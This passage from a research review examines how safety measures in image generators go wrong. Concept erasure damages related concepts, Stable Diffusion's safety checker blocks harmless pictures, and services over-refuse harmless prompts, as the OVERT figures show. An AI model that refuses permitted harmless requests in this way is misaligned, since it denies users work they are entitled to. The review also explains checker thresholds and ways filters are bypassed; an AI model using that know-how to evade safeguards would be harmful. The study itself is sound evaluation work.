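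The overall losses are hard to reconcile with the finding by Bui and colleagues that damage stays local. Most objects are unrelated to cups, so damage to a few related objects would barely lower an average over all the others. SEE's longer prompts may be easier to break. Some of its failures also involve unrelated objects. After erasing "green broccoli", the models couldn't draw a green handbag, and after erasing "large bed", they couldn't draw a red clock. Reporting results for plain object names separately from those for prompts with attributes would show how much of the loss comes from the attributes.

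After a broad class was erased, the models could usually still draw its members. With "vehicle" erased they still drew bicycles, and with "food" erased they still drew a large pizza. Saha and colleagues report that in eight of the 11 classes, members still appeared at least 80 per cent of the time with every erasure method. Their CLIP figures support only seven, ranging from vehicles at 92 to 95 per cent down to sports equipment at 81 to 85 per cent. Kitchen and indoor objects were the most affected, but they still appeared more than half the time.

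The prompts used to test attribute leakage described two objects and gave an attribute to the erased one, as in "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". With "couch" erased, the plant tended to come out blue. In another example, the bench disappeared and the attention for "wooden" moved to a bird, which came out made of wood. The adjective is still in the prompt after the noun has lost its effect, so the model applies the colour or material to whatever object is left.

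A CLIP-based judge could exaggerate this increase because it has to choose from a set of labels. Once the couch is gone, it may choose "blue potted plant" because no other label fits better. The other three judges answered questions about the pictures and gave nearly the same figures, so the increase is probably real. But the original model already misplaced the attribute about a third of the time, so a single blue plant doesn't show that "couch" was erased from the model.

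Erasing 63 variants of "couch" one after another removed couches more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. Erasing variants in sequence might also close the gap for "red car", but the comparison measured only how well couches were removed, and 63 successive edits could badly distort the model's images of chairs.

### Deciding where an erasure should stop

Zhang and colleagues propose SELECT, a method that directly addresses the boundary between the erased target and related concepts. A language model suggests related concepts that lack the target's defining features. SELECT discards any that are still associated with the target's usual surroundings, maps the target to the best one left and protects several others from change. The table shows averages over nine objects, including cats, bananas and Spider-Man, erased with a fast method called SPEED.

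| Replacement | Target recognised | Synonyms recognised | Neighbours recognised | Unrelated things recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| General word, such as "sky" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in removing the target, while neighbours gained only about one percentage point. Mapping to the empty text had hardly worked for some objects, and CLIP still recognised a dog in 97.5 per cent of images after the developer's edit. SELECT changes both the replacement and the list of protected words, so we can't tell from the table which change helped. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, as did the TICoE, GrOCE and VisualErase teams, and no independent comparison covers all four.

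*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) removes words from the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It links words with similar vectors into a network, selects a cluster around the target and cuts matching words from the prompt before it reaches the model. The FID between images of three other cartoon characters before and after erasing Snoopy was 0, compared with 93 to 101 for MACE and about 24 for SPEED.

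A score of exactly 0 means that the images were identical, because the method had found nothing to cut in those prompts. It is little evidence of how the method affects words inside the cluster. In an illustration by Han and colleagues, the cluster around "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda", so someone who asks for a panda would presumably not get one. The method also depends heavily on where the cluster's boundary lies. When Han and colleagues skipped the step that identifies the cluster, the FID for other characters rose from 0 to 427.

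In another of their tests, the erased concepts were violence, shooting and pornography, and the harmless subject was Hello Kitty. Her pictures had an FID of 90 with MACE and 6 with AdaVD, a method that edits activations during generation. FID measures any kind of change, so some of the pictures may still be good but show her in a different pose. Even so, erasing these concepts can change pictures of an unrelated cartoon character.

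### Things that only look alike

Some erasure methods learn from pictures of the unwanted thing as well as its name. This helps against prompts that describe a gun without using the word "gun", but the model can also learn to avoid the gun's shape. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this by erasing guns, or a freshwater fish called the tench, and then asking for harmless things with a similar shape or setting. TICoE is their own method, Co-Erasing is an earlier method that uses images, and ESD and UCE use text alone.

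| Erased | Requested | Original model | ESD | UCE | Co-Erasing | TICoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Phone | 98.0% | 79.6% | 93.9% | 53.1% | 95.9% |
| Gun | Camera | 92.5% | 68.3% | 87.3% | 39.7% | 92.1% |
| Gun | Umbrella | 96.3% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 55.6% | 96.3% |
| Tench | Whale | 97.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 95.5% |
| Tench | Goldfish | 98.2% | 75.9% | 59.6% | 48.1% | 96.3% |

Co-Erasing more than halved the success rate for cameras and cut the rate for umbrellas by about 40 percentage points. Most of these percentages are consistent with samples of roughly 45 to 65 images, so the large drops are probably real, but a gap of five points could be due to chance.

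The usual quality check barely detected the problem. Co-Erasing and TICoE had the same CLIP score, 0.304, for how well images matched everyday captions, few of which mention anything that resembles a gun.

TICoE is meant to separate the unwanted thing, such as a gun, from features that merely accompany it. It mixes the vectors of many phrases for that thing and analyzes reference pictures at three scales. It did better than the other methods on every item in the table, but Li and colleagues chose the items.

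### Nudity and ordinary pictures of people

The human body is the most important related concept for a safety measure to preserve. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can fail to draw anyone for the prompt "A person" after a developer has erased nudity. Erasing Van Gogh also removed stars from pictures, and erasing the tench removed fresh water. People counted the persons, stars and water still in the images, and found that existing methods often lost them. These things appear in pictures with the erased concepts but aren't synonyms for them.

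Kim and colleagues also propose a remedy that collects words describing images of the target and protects the harmless ones during training. Its filter excludes words too close to nudity, such as "naked", "stripped" and "body". The method therefore protects "person" but not "body", which is a drawback for anyone who needs an anatomical drawing.

Common scoring methods can reward this damage. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which introduces an erasure method that steers a few internal features, uses a standard count of exposed body parts in which a lower total is better. The total includes armpits, bellies and feet, so a model that can no longer draw a bare foot looks safer. For an earlier method, Forget-Me-Not, these three body parts made up 219 of 424 detections. AdvUnlearn's images contained no bellies and 13 feet.

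*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) instead treats such losses as excessive erasure. SalUn, which trains on unsafe images, did worst. The paper attributes this to the model learning to associate the whole human body with nudity.

In the VisualErase comparison, erasing nudity also affected everyday requests. SalUn raised the FID on 30,000 ordinary captions from 14.0 to 31.1 and lowered the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) from 26.6 to 23.7. MACE had a better FID than the original model, at 12.8, but its CLIP score was only 24.2, so its pictures looked realistic but matched their captions less well. Missing people might account for part of these losses, which could be tested by scoring captions with and without people separately.

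There is much less evidence for medical subjects and classical art. *UnHype* (2026), another erasure method, warns that "nude" and "naked" in the names of cosmetics colours, in animal names or in medical illustrations may change the picture, but this is an expectation and no rate is given. A method trained to dress naked figures would probably also dress or blur a marble Venus, though this is a guess based on its training target.

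It is also unclear which groups of people erasure distorts most. SEE excludes people, and Kim and colleagues score only the word "person". In the SAEmnesia table, Forget-Me-Not's images contained 155 exposed female breasts and 19 male ones, so the prompts or the model produce far more naked women than men. Erasure might therefore distort ordinary pictures of women more than those of men. A simple first test would be to compare "a woman at the beach" with "a man at the beach", across ages and skin colours and with matching seeds.

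### Listing the damaged words in advance

Developers can roughly predict which harmless words erasure will damage. Words close to the target in meaning are at risk, and so are words that the model already drew poorly. Zhang and colleagues had a language model list three to five neighbours of each target. In their controlled test, erasure damaged these neighbours more than randomly chosen words.

However, similarity between words isn't enough to predict which harmless words an erased model will distort. It would put "naked" at the top of the list for nudity and might miss "person". It gives little reason to expect that erasing guns would distort umbrellas, and none to expect that erasing a large bed would distort a red clock. A developer would need to add things that appear in the same pictures as the target, things of the same shape and phrases with the same adjective, and the studies don't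 yet show how to weigh these. The effects also depend on the erasure method: UCE preserved cameras better than ESD did, but goldfish worse.

Applying the edit and checking the results is more reliable. A developer can run several thousand common words through the original and edited models, compare the noise predictions for the same latents, and generate images for the words whose predictions changed most. Users can't make this comparison without the original weights, and they may not know which concept the developer erased.

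### Judges that share the model's habits

Much of this evidence depends on CLIP, which is also the text encoder inside the models under test. SELECT uses it to recognise objects, and SEE uses it alongside question-answering models that were also trained on captioned images. Kim and colleagues use CLIP to find candidate words for protection and later to score whether they were preserved. If CLIP associates two concepts too closely, the same error can affect both the generated images and their scores.

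Such judges also answer only yes or no to questions like "Is there a wine glass in the image?", so a missing glass, a melted one and a cup in its place can all get the same mark. Those differences matter when someone is trying to work out why a picture went wrong.

Kim and colleagues checked their CLIP-based score against human counts and found a correlation of 0.905. The main exception was a method called STEREO, whose images contained people so degraded that they were barely recognisable. The human counters included these malformed figures, which are the kind users complain about, but the CLIP-based score often excluded them.

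Specialised detectors also make mistakes. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged images that were censored or not explicit, so they replaced it with a vision-language model. Across three of their seven kinds of attack, a celebrity detector identified Taylor Swift in a total of eight images from an erased model, but none looked recognisably like her. An image can therefore count as a failure of erasure even when the unwanted content is gone.

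## Audits of filters that block prompts and images

A filter either passes or blocks a prompt or image, so its mistakes are easier to count than those of a model with erased concepts, which can spoil a picture to any degree. Stable Diffusion's output checker misses many images that people consider unsafe and blacks out some harmless ones. Commercial services block harmless prompts far more often when the prompts sound dangerous. In a 2025 test, they refused between about a fifth and a half of such prompts.

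### What the output checker compares

In the code that Hugging Face publishes, the output checker's only input is the finished picture, which CLIP's image encoder turns into a vector. The checker then computes the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored vectors, each of which stands for an unwanted concept and has its own threshold:

score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

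The code rounds each of the 17 scores to three decimals and marks the picture as unsafe if any rounded score is above zero. An earlier copy of the code, Hugging Face's *safety checker*, then turns the picture black by setting every pixel to zero.

The adjustment is normally 0. Before checking the 17 concepts, the checker compares the picture with three other vectors, labelled "special care" in the code. If the picture matches any of them, the adjustment becomes 0.01, which in effect lowers all 17 thresholds by that amount. According to a comment in the code, a higher adjustment makes the filter stronger but may also block more harmless images. Boykis (2022) remarks that this part is manual and depends on human judgement, despite all the deep learning around it.

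The code does not list the concepts or the threshold values, which come with the checker's weights. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers later reverse-engineered the concepts, recovering 15 exactly and two approximately. All 17 concern nudity, as *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) points out, so the checker was never a general test for harmful pictures.

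Even rounding can change whether the filter blocks an image. The same file contains a second version of the check, for a different model format, that doesn't round scores. The first version rounds a score of 0.0004 to zero and lets the image through, but the second turns the image black.

### How a harmless change crosses the line

The figures below, including the thresholds, are invented to illustrate how a negative prompt can change the checker's decision. They cover one concept and one special-care vector for the prompt "portrait of a woman" with the same seed.

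| Negative prompt | What changes | Special-care similarity (threshold 0.210) | Adjustment | Concept similarity (threshold 0.200) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.205 | 0 | 0.194 | −0.006 | Shown |
| "Glasses" | The head turns and more of the neck shows | 0.206 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.003 | Black |
| "Blurry" | The background becomes plainer | 0.212 | 0.01 | 0.194 | 0.004 | Black |

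With "glasses", the new pose moves the picture slightly closer to the unwanted concept. With "blurry", the picture is no closer to that concept, but it now matches a special-care vector, so the filter applies stricter thresholds and blocks it. In both cases the user sees a black square after typing an innocent word and may conclude that the word is banned.

Koulischer and colleagues found that unrelated negative prompts changed images nearly as much as related ones, so almost any word could cause such a shift in a picture already near a threshold. How often this happens is unknown, but anyone with open weights could find out by recording the 17 scores for a few thousand pictures generated with and without a negative prompt.

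The checker checks each picture in a batch separately, so a user who asks for four portraits may get three and a black square. If it wrongly blocks 2 per cent of pictures and its mistakes are independent, about 8 per cent of four-picture batches will contain at least one wrongly blocked picture.

### How often the checker is wrong

*Adversarial Nibbler* was a public contest in 2023 to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. Participants submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images, with the images generated by DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and five trained raters judged each pair. When Quaye and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion's safety checker on the images, it flagged 40 per cent of those that most raters hadn't marked as safe and about 4 per cent (roughly 20) of the safe ones.

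Neither rate applies to everyday use. Participants had chosen every image because they thought it was harmful, so the "safe" ones were mostly borderline. Many of the unsafe ones showed violence, which the checker wasn't built to detect. Some of the generators also had their own filters, which may have already removed the most obvious cases.

Other test sets give quite different figures. El Khader and colleagues reproduce results from a 2023 study in which the checker found 52 per cent of unsafe images, and only 59 per cent of the images it flagged were unsafe. Its accuracy was 75 per cent, which implies that it flagged around 15 per cent of the safe images. Schramowski and colleagues decided not to evaluate Safe Latent Diffusion with the checker because of the checker's "high false positive rate", though they considered it suitable for warning users. The hosting company Replicate turns on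 a safety checker by default for SDXL and Flux on its website, but acknowledges in its documentation, *Safety checking*, that the checker can be too restrictive.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a broader audit, compared eight image classifiers on about 10,000 photographs and generated pictures. It scored each classifier with F1, which combines missed images and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.83 for photographs but 0.73 for generated pictures, the only kind it checks in normal use.

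For hateful content, the CLIP-based classifier Q16 wrongly flagged 17 per cent of safe images and missed 31 per cent of unsafe ones. GPT-4V, a larger model, missed only 14 per cent of unsafe images but wrongly flagged 43 per cent of safe ones. Qu and colleagues counted refusals to answer as "unsafe", which may account for some of GPT-4V's false alarms. They had also collected the images by searching for unsafe keywords, so many of the safe ones were borderline, and their human annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

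Most of the pictures that a checker blocks can be safe even if its false-alarm rate is low, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one picture in 100 is unsafe, and that the checker flags 40 per cent of unsafe pictures and 2 per cent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 pictures, it will correctly block 40 and wrongly block 198, so about five in six of the black squares that users get will have replaced safe pictures.

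### Three ways to read a prompt

Different kinds of prompt filter react to different words. The simplest kind, a word list, blocks any request that contains a listed string, regardless of context, so a ban on "breast" would also block a recipe for chicken breast. El Khader and colleagues say Midjourney reportedly blocked such keywords, but they found no public documentation of how its filter worked.

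A text classifier learns from labelled examples and scores the whole prompt, so its mistakes depend on its training data. Quaye and colleagues ran three classifiers, or sets of classifiers, on the contest's prompts. The table shows the share that each one flagged among prompts that most raters considered safe and among the rest.

| Classifier | Trained on | Safe prompts flagged | Other prompts flagged |
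|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Comments from online forums | 0% | 0.6% |
| "Inappropriate text" classifier | Reddit posts | 48% | 61% |
| Set of private classifiers | Not published | 16% | 31% |

The same harmless prompt could pass one filter and fail another. Perspective screens for insults and threats, which descriptions of pictures seldom contain. The Reddit classifier flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts but missed about two fifths of the harmful ones.

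Flagging a safe-looking prompt isn't always a mistake, though, because the prompt can still produce an unsafe image. The private classifiers flagged 132 prompts that people had judged safe, and 37 per cent of those prompts had produced images that people judged unsafe. In the other 63 per cent of cases, a filter would have blocked a harmless picture.

Classifiers can also react to features unrelated to a prompt's meaning. El Khader and colleagues built DiffGuard, a text filter for image generators, and tested it on 600 prompts, 400 of them safe. With the prompts left as typed, the smallest version wrongly flagged 45 per cent of the safe ones. It flagged only 2 per cent after the researchers changed capitals to lower case and removed punctuation and numbers. For the medium version, the same changes cut the rate from 52 per cent to zero but raised the share of unsafe prompts it missed from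 2 to 20 per cent.

The third option is to have a language model read the prompt. It can in principle distinguish a video game scene from a real crime, or a medical diagram from pornography, but its answer depends on how the developer words the instructions. In the image audit by Qu and colleagues, GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when they asked only whether a picture was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when they added definitions.

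Irrelevant context can also change whether a model refuses a request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) measured refusals by chat models that accept images. GPT-4o mini refused 2 per cent of neutral requests and 12 per cent of harmless requests that sounded toxic. Adding a blank image to the same text left the first rate at 2 per cent but raised the second to 46 per cent. These models were answering questions, not screening prompts for an image generator, so the rates don't apply directly to prompt filters, but they suggest that a language model's errors are concentrated on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

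### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of over-refusal in image generators. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. One prompt requests an image of James Bond's driving record, which resembles an invasion of privacy but is harmless because Bond is fictional.

For seven of the categories, Cheng and colleagues started with harmless questions from a collection for testing chatbots. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, turned the questions into descriptions of pictures and wrote variations. It wrote the prompts for violence and discrimination directly, because the chatbot questions in those categories were too mild or too odd. It then removed prompts that had become harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and found that, in every category, more than 92 per cent of those Gemini had judged harmless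 were harmless.

After removing near-duplicates, the team gave each prompt to Chameleon-7B, a model that can decline in words, eight times and kept those it refused often enough. OVERT therefore consists of prompts that at least one model tends to refuse, so its refusal rates are a poor guide to how often a service refuses everyday requests.

The main test used 200 prompts per category. Gemini also turned these into harmful counterparts, of which 1,785 remained after filtering. Cheng and colleagues counted an error message, a written refusal or a black image as a refusal. They tested DALL-E 3 through both its programming interface (API) and the ChatGPT website, and set FLUX1.1 Pro to its strictest level. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had only the output checker. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

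| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, website | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy, organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
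| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average, harmless prompts** | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| **Average, harmful prompts** | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |

The pattern partly reflects the stage at which each filter runs. Cheng and colleagues say that FLUX1.1 Pro checks the finished image. It refused most of the harmless prompts about violence but very few about copyright, which is hard to judge from a picture alone. The two versions of DALL-E 3 differed by 80 percentage points in how often they refused prompts about individual privacy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website version uses the same filters as the other, with stricter settings.

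The last column shows how Stable Diffusion's output checker performed on a recent model. The checker blocked 2 per cent of the harmless requests overall and 7.5 per cent of those in the sexual category. It blocked only 16.5 per cent of the harmful sexual prompts. Another 60 per cent of those prompts produced pictures that the checker let through and a panel of three vision-language models judged harmful.

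The services' filters may have been right to refuse some "harmless" prompts, because such prompts can still produce harmful images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated images for nearly all of them, and the panel judged about 11 per cent of the results harmful, and 22 per cent for copyright. Such images could explain a small part of the refusals, but not a refusal rate of 50 per cent.

### Whether safety has to cost this much

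Cheng and colleagues report a strong trade-off in which models that were better at avoiding harmful pictures also refused more harmless prompts. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. But their chart plots each model separately for four groups of categories, and some groups attract more refusals from nearly every model. Ranking only the five models' overall averages gives a correlation of 0.7, which is weak evidence with so few models.

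The averages also include a clear exception, DALL-E 3, which through the API refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. Some over-refusal must therefore come from filters failing to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, and a better filter could reduce it without letting more harmful prompts through.

The results for illegal activities were similar. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 per cent of the harmless prompts in that category but only 58.4 per cent of their harmful counterparts, and the DALL-E 3 website refused 74 and 67 per cent respectively. In one pair, a service refused a request for a video-game scene about smuggling but accepted the version about real smugglers, an error that makes a filter less useful without making it safer.

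### What rewriting the prompt changes

Some services, including DALL-E, rewrite a prompt before passing it to the image model. Cheng and colleagues tested whether this could reduce over-refusal by having Gemini rephrase harmless prompts in two categories. People judged whether the rephrased prompts kept their original meaning.

| Category | Meaning kept | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, website | FLUX1.1 Pro |
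|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Refusals fell in every case, sometimes to almost none, but rewriting changed the meaning of about a third of the prompts about sexual content and more than half of those about illegal activities. When a service rewrites prompts without telling the user, it may replace a visible refusal with a picture of something else. That picture is also a refusal-like distortion, even though the network's weights and the guidance formula are unchanged, and it would be hard to distinguish from the substitutions made by a model that has had concepts erased.

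### Refusals by models of 2026

Newer services differ from one another even more. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 did so for 0.3 per cent. Nano Banana 2 refused 44.0 per cent of prompts about race, 29.9 per cent about religion and 19.0 per cent about professions. These included neutral requests, such as one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women, which the service refused on all three seeds. When a refusal repeats across seeds, the prompt probably triggered it, rather than a particular generated image.

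These refusals also distort other measurements. *IMPLICIT-Bench* notes that Nano Banana 2's average bias score covers a different set of prompts from the other models' scores, because the refused prompts produced no image to judge.

GPT Image 2 can still over-refuse, despite its low rate on that test. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, it refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some requests that models in that benchmark refused succeeded when the testers repeated them, so a single attempt doesn't reliably show what a service allows.

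Even programmers often can't tell what was blocked. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found that the error code for filtered content could refer to the prompt, to an image the service had generated but not shown, or to both. Nano Banana had no such code and returned only "UNKNOWN". The testers had to treat that as a sign of moderation because it appeared for prompts other services had refused.

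### Does the filter read the negative prompt?

For someone running Stable Diffusion at home with only the standard output checker, putting "nudity" in the negative prompt can't itself trigger the checker, because the checker receives no text. If the negative prompt works, the checker should be less likely to flag the image and replace it with a black one.

It is not established whether hosted services pass the negative prompt to their text filters. If they do, the effect depends on the filter. A word list would block "nudity" in either prompt. A text classifier that receives both prompts joined together would score "portrait of a woman, nudity, blood" as though the user wanted all three. A language model could handle the request correctly, but only if the developer specified that the second prompt lists things to leave out. Listing unwanted content in the negative prompt could therefore reduce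 blocked images on one service and cause rejections on another.

Negated wording is a simpler case, because a prompt filter always reads "no blood" when it appears in the main prompt. A filter that uses a word list would match "blood" and ignore "no".

A provider could state in its documentation whether its filter checks negative prompts. If the provider hasn't done so, a researcher could send the service the same harmless prompt many times with the negative prompt empty, with a neutral word in it, and with a sensitive word in it. If rejections increased only with the sensitive word, the filter would probably be checking the negative prompt. Timing would help confirm this, since a prompt filter can reject a request within moments, while an output checker can run only after the image is generated.

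## Observation of released models

Soon after Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were released, users complained that the models drew people badly, and many blamed the removal of adult images from the training data. Stability AI, the developer, agreed that its filter had caused problems in 2.0. It gave a vaguer explanation for 3 Medium, and nobody outside the company has established the cause of that model's problems.

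### A filter that removed people

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. According to *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained the model on an "aesthetic" subset of LAION-5B, a public image collection, after removing adult content with LAION's detector. The new version also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained.

The model card on Azure AI, Microsoft's catalogue of models, gives the filter's threshold as an "unsafe" score of 0.1 and describes this as conservative. If the score is a probability, the filter would reject a beach photograph rated 80 per cent likely to be harmless. Pictures of swimmers and dancers probably score higher than pictures of buildings, so a strict threshold would remove a larger share of them.

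Stability AI, the developer, confirmed this in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). It said the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get similar pictures of people, while pictures of architecture, wildlife and landscapes had improved. This is useful evidence because developers rarely trace a side effect to their own safety measure, but the company didn't publish how many people the filter removed or how much worse the pictures became.

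Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made celebrities and adult content harder to generate. Users also complained that artists' names had stopped working in prompts. A nudity filter probably didn't cause this, since most of those artists didn't paint nudes. The new encoder is a more likely cause, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* identifies it as the component that had changed drastically.

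For version 2.1, Stability AI loosened the filter so that it still removed adult content but rejected fewer harmless images. It then trained version 2.0 further on the newly filtered data and reported better anatomy and hands. Because the two versions share an encoder, comparing them is the closest the release history comes to a test of the filter. But the company also lists more data and more training as differences, and either could explain the improvement.

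### Why version 2 seemed to need negative prompts

Stability AI wrote that negative prompts had "worked wonders" with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and worked even better with 2.1. Its sample portrait of a woman used a negative prompt that included "poorly drawn face" and "deformed", so the picture doesn't show what the model draws without one. But the company wrote that adding "too many fingers" as a negative prompt only occasionally fixed hands.

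Stable Diffusion Art's *How to use negative prompts?* agrees with the blogger Max Woolf that negative prompts matter for Stable Diffusion 2. Woolf compared additions to the main prompt with additions to the negative prompt, using the same seed for each subject. Negative prompts such as "ugly, boring, bad anatomy" made a portrait of Steve Jobs clearer. They also improved an avocado-shaped armchair, which a list of flattering terms in the main prompt had ruined. But when he asked for a cartoon hedgehog with human teeth, the negative prompts gradually removed the teeth. This fits the theory, because human teeth on a hedgehog presumably resemble bad anatomy, and the subtraction penalises whatever the two prompts share.

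Woolf ran these tests only on version 2.0, so they can't show that it needed negative prompts more than version 1.5 did. Stock negative prompts also help models from other developers. In *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used terms such as "worst quality" and "bad anatomy" as negative prompts for PixArt-α. Its average score on a measure of human preference rose from 29.07 to 30.42, although the score for photographs barely improved. The benefit that users saw in version 2.0 may therefore be unrelated to the removal of nudity from its training data. Main-prompt phrases that worked with OpenAI's encoder may have stopped working, and users may have found that negative prompts could replace them.

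### Women lying on grass

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024. *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* promised realistic hands and faces, thanks partly to a new autoencoder, and mentioned "numerous safeguards". The company's FAQ, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, adds that the developers filtered the training data, added "embedded safeguards" and trained the model to resist unsafe requests. The FAQ doesn't explain how the safeguards work. They could include concept erasure or training on preferred images.

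Users soon posted pictures of malformed people. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. The prompts were often harmless, such as "Woman laying on a beach" in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024). Women lying on grass became a running joke. These pictures show that the failures happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people share the worst ones.

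Many users thought that the model drew bodies badly because Stability AI had removed adult images from its training data. Justin Maier, the head of the model-sharing site Civitai, also blamed "safety". The company did filter out explicit images, according to its research paper, but 404 Media's reporter didn't know whether the filtering had caused the problem, and Stability AI didn't answer his questions.

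Maier had made the same complaint about SDXL, the previous model. But BentoML, which sells software for running models, found SDXL better at human figures than Stable Diffusion 3. If Stability AI filtered the training data for both, filtering alone can't explain why Stable Diffusion 3 was worse, unless its filter was much stricter.

Stability AI's reply, *License Update*, attributes the faults mainly to body poses and words "too rarely seen in the training set" and doesn't mention safety filtering. The two explanations are compatible, since a filter that removes explicit images would also remove many pictures of people lying down. But the pose could be rare for other reasons. According to the model card, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the developers fine-tuned the model on 30 million images selected for quality and style, and that selection may have favoured people standing up.

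Model size is another possible cause. Medium has two billion parameters, while Large, which was at first available only through the company's online service, has eight billion. One forum user ran the same prompt on both and got a much better picture from Large. A single pair of pictures is weak evidence, but a larger comparison would be informative if both versions had the same training data and safeguards.

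### Sexual terms in the negative prompt

404 Media reports that some Stable Diffusion 3 users got better-rendered bodies by putting sexual terms in the negative prompt, even though they had asked for nothing sexual. If true, this would be a direct interaction between a negative prompt and a safety measure.

One explanation is that the safety training taught the model to produce malformed bodies for words such as "nude". Using "nude" as a negative prompt would then subtract the model's prediction for malformed bodies. Suppose a prediction has two components, "person" and "malformed", and the model predicts (1, 0.4) for a woman lying on grass and (0.3, 1) for "nude". Plain guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives (7.5, 3.0), which leans towards a malformed body. Adding "nude" as the negative prompt gives about (5.6, −3.5), which leans away from one. Similarly, using "Van Gogh" as a negative prompt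 would subtract "painting" in a model that had learned to treat the two alike.

Chance could also explain the reports, since almost any negative prompt changes a picture's layout and users are more likely to post about a trick that worked.

BentoML used the negative prompt "distorted, disfigured, deformed, ugly" when generating images of a young woman lying on grass. It didn't help and even produced incomplete bodies. Images that fit "deformed" still contain bodies, so subtracting "deformed" could weaken the body along with the deformity, but a few images from an informal test can't confirm this.

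A proper test would generate several hundred images of a woman lying on grass, using the same seeds with three negative prompts: an empty one, a sexual term and an unrelated word. People who don't know which negative prompt was used for each image would count the malformed bodies. If the sexual term led to fewer malformed bodies than the unrelated word on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but not on SDXL, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

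### Too many changes at once

In October 2024 Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a picture of a woman lying on grass, which PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) interpreted as the company joking about itself. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* concedes that the earlier release "didn't fully meet our standards" but doesn't name a cause. The company said it took safety precautions from the early stages of developing 3.5, so safety work doesn't have to ruin pictures of people lying down. The earlier model's safety measures may have been different, so they could still have caused its problems with such pictures.

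The table lists what the developer is known to have changed at each release.

| Change of version | Data and safety | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.0 | Strict filter for adult content, different selection of images | New text encoder, option of higher resolution |
| 2.0 to 2.1 | Looser filter, more data | More training |
| SDXL to 3 Medium | Filtered and synthetic data, unspecified safeguards | Transformer instead of U-Net, three text encoders, new autoencoder, fewer parameters |
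| 3 Medium to 3.5 Medium | Unspecified precautions | Revised transformer, new training methods, more parameters |

In every row, something other than safety measures could explain why bodies look better or worse. Using the same prompt and seed across versions doesn't solve this, because the same seed leads to a different picture in a different network. Isolating the filter's effect requires training the same model twice and changing only the training images.

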